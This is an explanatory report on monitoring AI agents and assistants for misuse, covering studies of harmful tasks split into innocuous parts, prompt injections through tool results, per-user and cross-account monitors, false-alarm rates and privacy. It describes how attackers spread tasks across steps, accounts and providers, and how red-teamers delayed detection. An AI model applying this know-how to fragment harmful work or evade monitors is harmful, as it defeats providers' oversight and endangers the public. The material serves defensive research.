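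Pramod and colleagues used DecomposedHarm to build a larger test, published in October 2026. They started from 582 harmful tasks, typically in seven parts, and 583 harmless ones of the same form. A language model acted as the agent for each task and simulated its tools, producing 1,165 traces, or complete records of an agent at work.

The table shows how four monitors based on the same model performed when they could flag at most 10% of the harmless traces. A flag was "on time" if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completed the goal.

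| What the monitor read and judged | Harmful traces flagged | Flagged on time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another step had picked from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the conversation clearly helped, but the monitor that read only the current message did surprisingly well. One reason is that the agent often did something plainly harmful before the last part of a task, whereas the parts in DecompBench were more innocuous.

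Most of the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that many concerned preparatory steps. In one case, nothing harmful had happened. An early flag does prevent a leak, so a provider guarding against catastrophe might accept it, but at the school it could mean cutting off a student after his third revision question.

#### When the assistant refuses

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether monitors react to harm or just to a harmful subject. From 548 of the harmful traces, they made 1,644 copies that matched the original up to some point and then ended in a refusal. In copies where the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful step, nothing harmful had happened, so any flag was a false alarm. Even monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, depending on the monitor's underlying model, with a few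 models outside that range.

The monitor that judged the tasks together gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 with every model except the smallest, apparently because the message described the harm the agent was declining to do.

These flags have some use, since the user did ask for something harmful and a provider may want to know. But a monitor that cuts off the conversation at that point adds nothing to the assistant's refusal. It may also prevent the assistant from offering a safe alternative, which safe-completion training rewards.

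#### Harm that arrives through a tool

The same study included prompt injections, in which a web page, email or other tool result contains instructions that the agent mistakes for the user's. Pramod and colleagues measured how well each monitor separated harmful traces from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor that judged the tasks together scored 0.96 on divided tasks but only 0.52 on prompt injections. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action scored 0.95 on divided tasks and 0.985 on prompt injections. A monitor designed for one route may therefore be useless on another, and judging what the agent does seems safer.

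#### Cost and limits

Rereading the whole conversation at every step takes a lot of computation. In a conversation of 20 messages of 100 words each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 2,000 words, while one that starts again from the beginning after every message processes 21,000. Pramod and colleagues found that the gap is usually smaller in practice, and that small models can do the job. On divided tasks, both monitors that read the full conversation scored at least 0.90 with a model of 2 billion parameters.

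The traces are artificial, and one model wrote nearly everything in them. Language models also decided where the harm began, and in a sample of 40 traces, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time. The timing results are therefore rougher than the overall detection rates. Pramod and colleagues add that their results don't show how well monitors catch people who deliberately try to avoid them.

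Real agent sessions can also be far longer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which ran to about a million tokens. The probe flagged only 18 sessions (0.56%), even though each long session gave it many chances to raise a false alarm. In a separate test with human attackers, it reduced the estimated share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%.

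### Keeping a record for each user

When a user spreads a task over several conversations, a monitor needs a record of the earlier ones. The simplest record is a list of the user's latest requests, but in a busy account, ordinary requests soon push the suspicious ones off the list. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old. Whenever the user sent a new one, a language model read the list and decided whether the user was pursuing something harmful.

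The test used simulated users who had each made between 10 and 400 requests about hazardous biology. The harmful users' requests were parts of questions that well-guarded models refuse, while the harmless users' requests were parts of questions that models answer freely. A standard guard model that read one request at a time scored 0.60 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Training it on examples of divided questions raised its score to 0.76.

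Giving the trained guard model the list raised its score only slightly, to 0.79. A larger model improved from 0.71 to 0.86, so the list helped most when the model using it was able to connect the requests. Using the list added only one model call for each new request. But all the monitors raised many more false alarms when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's activity, as they would for most people who misuse a general-purpose assistant.

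### Comparing users with one another

Monitoring each account separately fails when someone spreads a harmful project across several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for related activity across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any user. When a group accumulates enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

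The researchers mixed hacking exercises that had been split into parts into harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of the harmful projects while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% while refusing 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, both caught a smaller share: 66% for the new monitor and 55% for the standard one, with 1.5% of harmless conversations refused. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the language model read only the most suspicious groups.

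Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, knowing fully how it worked. They found ways to delay detection, which led to improvements in the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same request after changing accounts. The researchers do not consider the problem solved, since someone who works hard enough at hiding the connections can still complete part of a task.

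Similar requests from many accounts can also be innocent. Thirty students revising for the same test will ask about the same methods in the same week, and their requests will look much like those of one student using thirty accounts. The hacking exercises did not test this case.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. A million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 111 false alarms for each harmful conversation it catches.

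This happens even though the monitor is quite accurate, because harmless conversations are so common. In Pramod and colleagues' test, where half the traces were harmful, about nine in ten flags from the monitor that was best at detection would have been correct. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in a thousand would be correct. They therefore recommend comparing monitors at a fixed rate of false alarms instead of by the share of flags that are correct.

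Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a lot. Anthropic's final classifier flags 0.05% of all traffic. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless conversations and still caught 90% of harmful ones would raise fewer than six false alarms for each true one.

A second check can also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and the 90 correct ones to 81. Real checks often make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. Combining Anthropic's probe and classifier helps more because they make different mistakes.

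False alarms also add up for each user. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a user who has 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one flag. Sending a flagged conversation to a second classifier does the user little harm, but closing accounts after a single flag would eventually punish most regular users.

### Privacy and what no provider can see

If people reviewed every alarm in this example, they would read the conversations of 9,999 innocent users to find 90 harmful ones. At five minutes per user, this would take about 840 hours. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn that good detection scores do not mean their monitors are ready to control real traffic.

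Monitors that store more of what users write intrude more on their privacy. The record that Brown and colleagues tested contains each user's most alarming requests, without the conversations that might explain them. For an innocent person, these could be questions about an illness, an abusive partner or the plot of a crime novel. A monitor that compares accounts also has to keep material from people who have done nothing wrong, and may give a language model one person's messages alongside a stranger's. Deleting records sooner protects users but removes the early messages of a task spread over a long period. OpenAI's short-lived safety summaries are one compromise.

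Account records also work only if the provider knows which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to create by checking identities or payments more strictly, as banks do. Stricter checks would burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as the critics of governments whom some assistants already serve poorly. A developer's account causes the opposite problem because many people can share it. If the school does not pass on user IDs, one student's requests could get the whole school blocked.

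A provider that identified every user and kept every message would still see only its own service. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that a user can send different parts of a task to different models, which no single company can detect from its own records. A limit on the total information each user receives has the same gap, because the provider cannot count what another company's model supplied.

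Many people will not divide their work so carefully. Anthropic connected the sessions behind the 2025 espionage campaign and banned the accounts, although some of the attacks had already succeeded.
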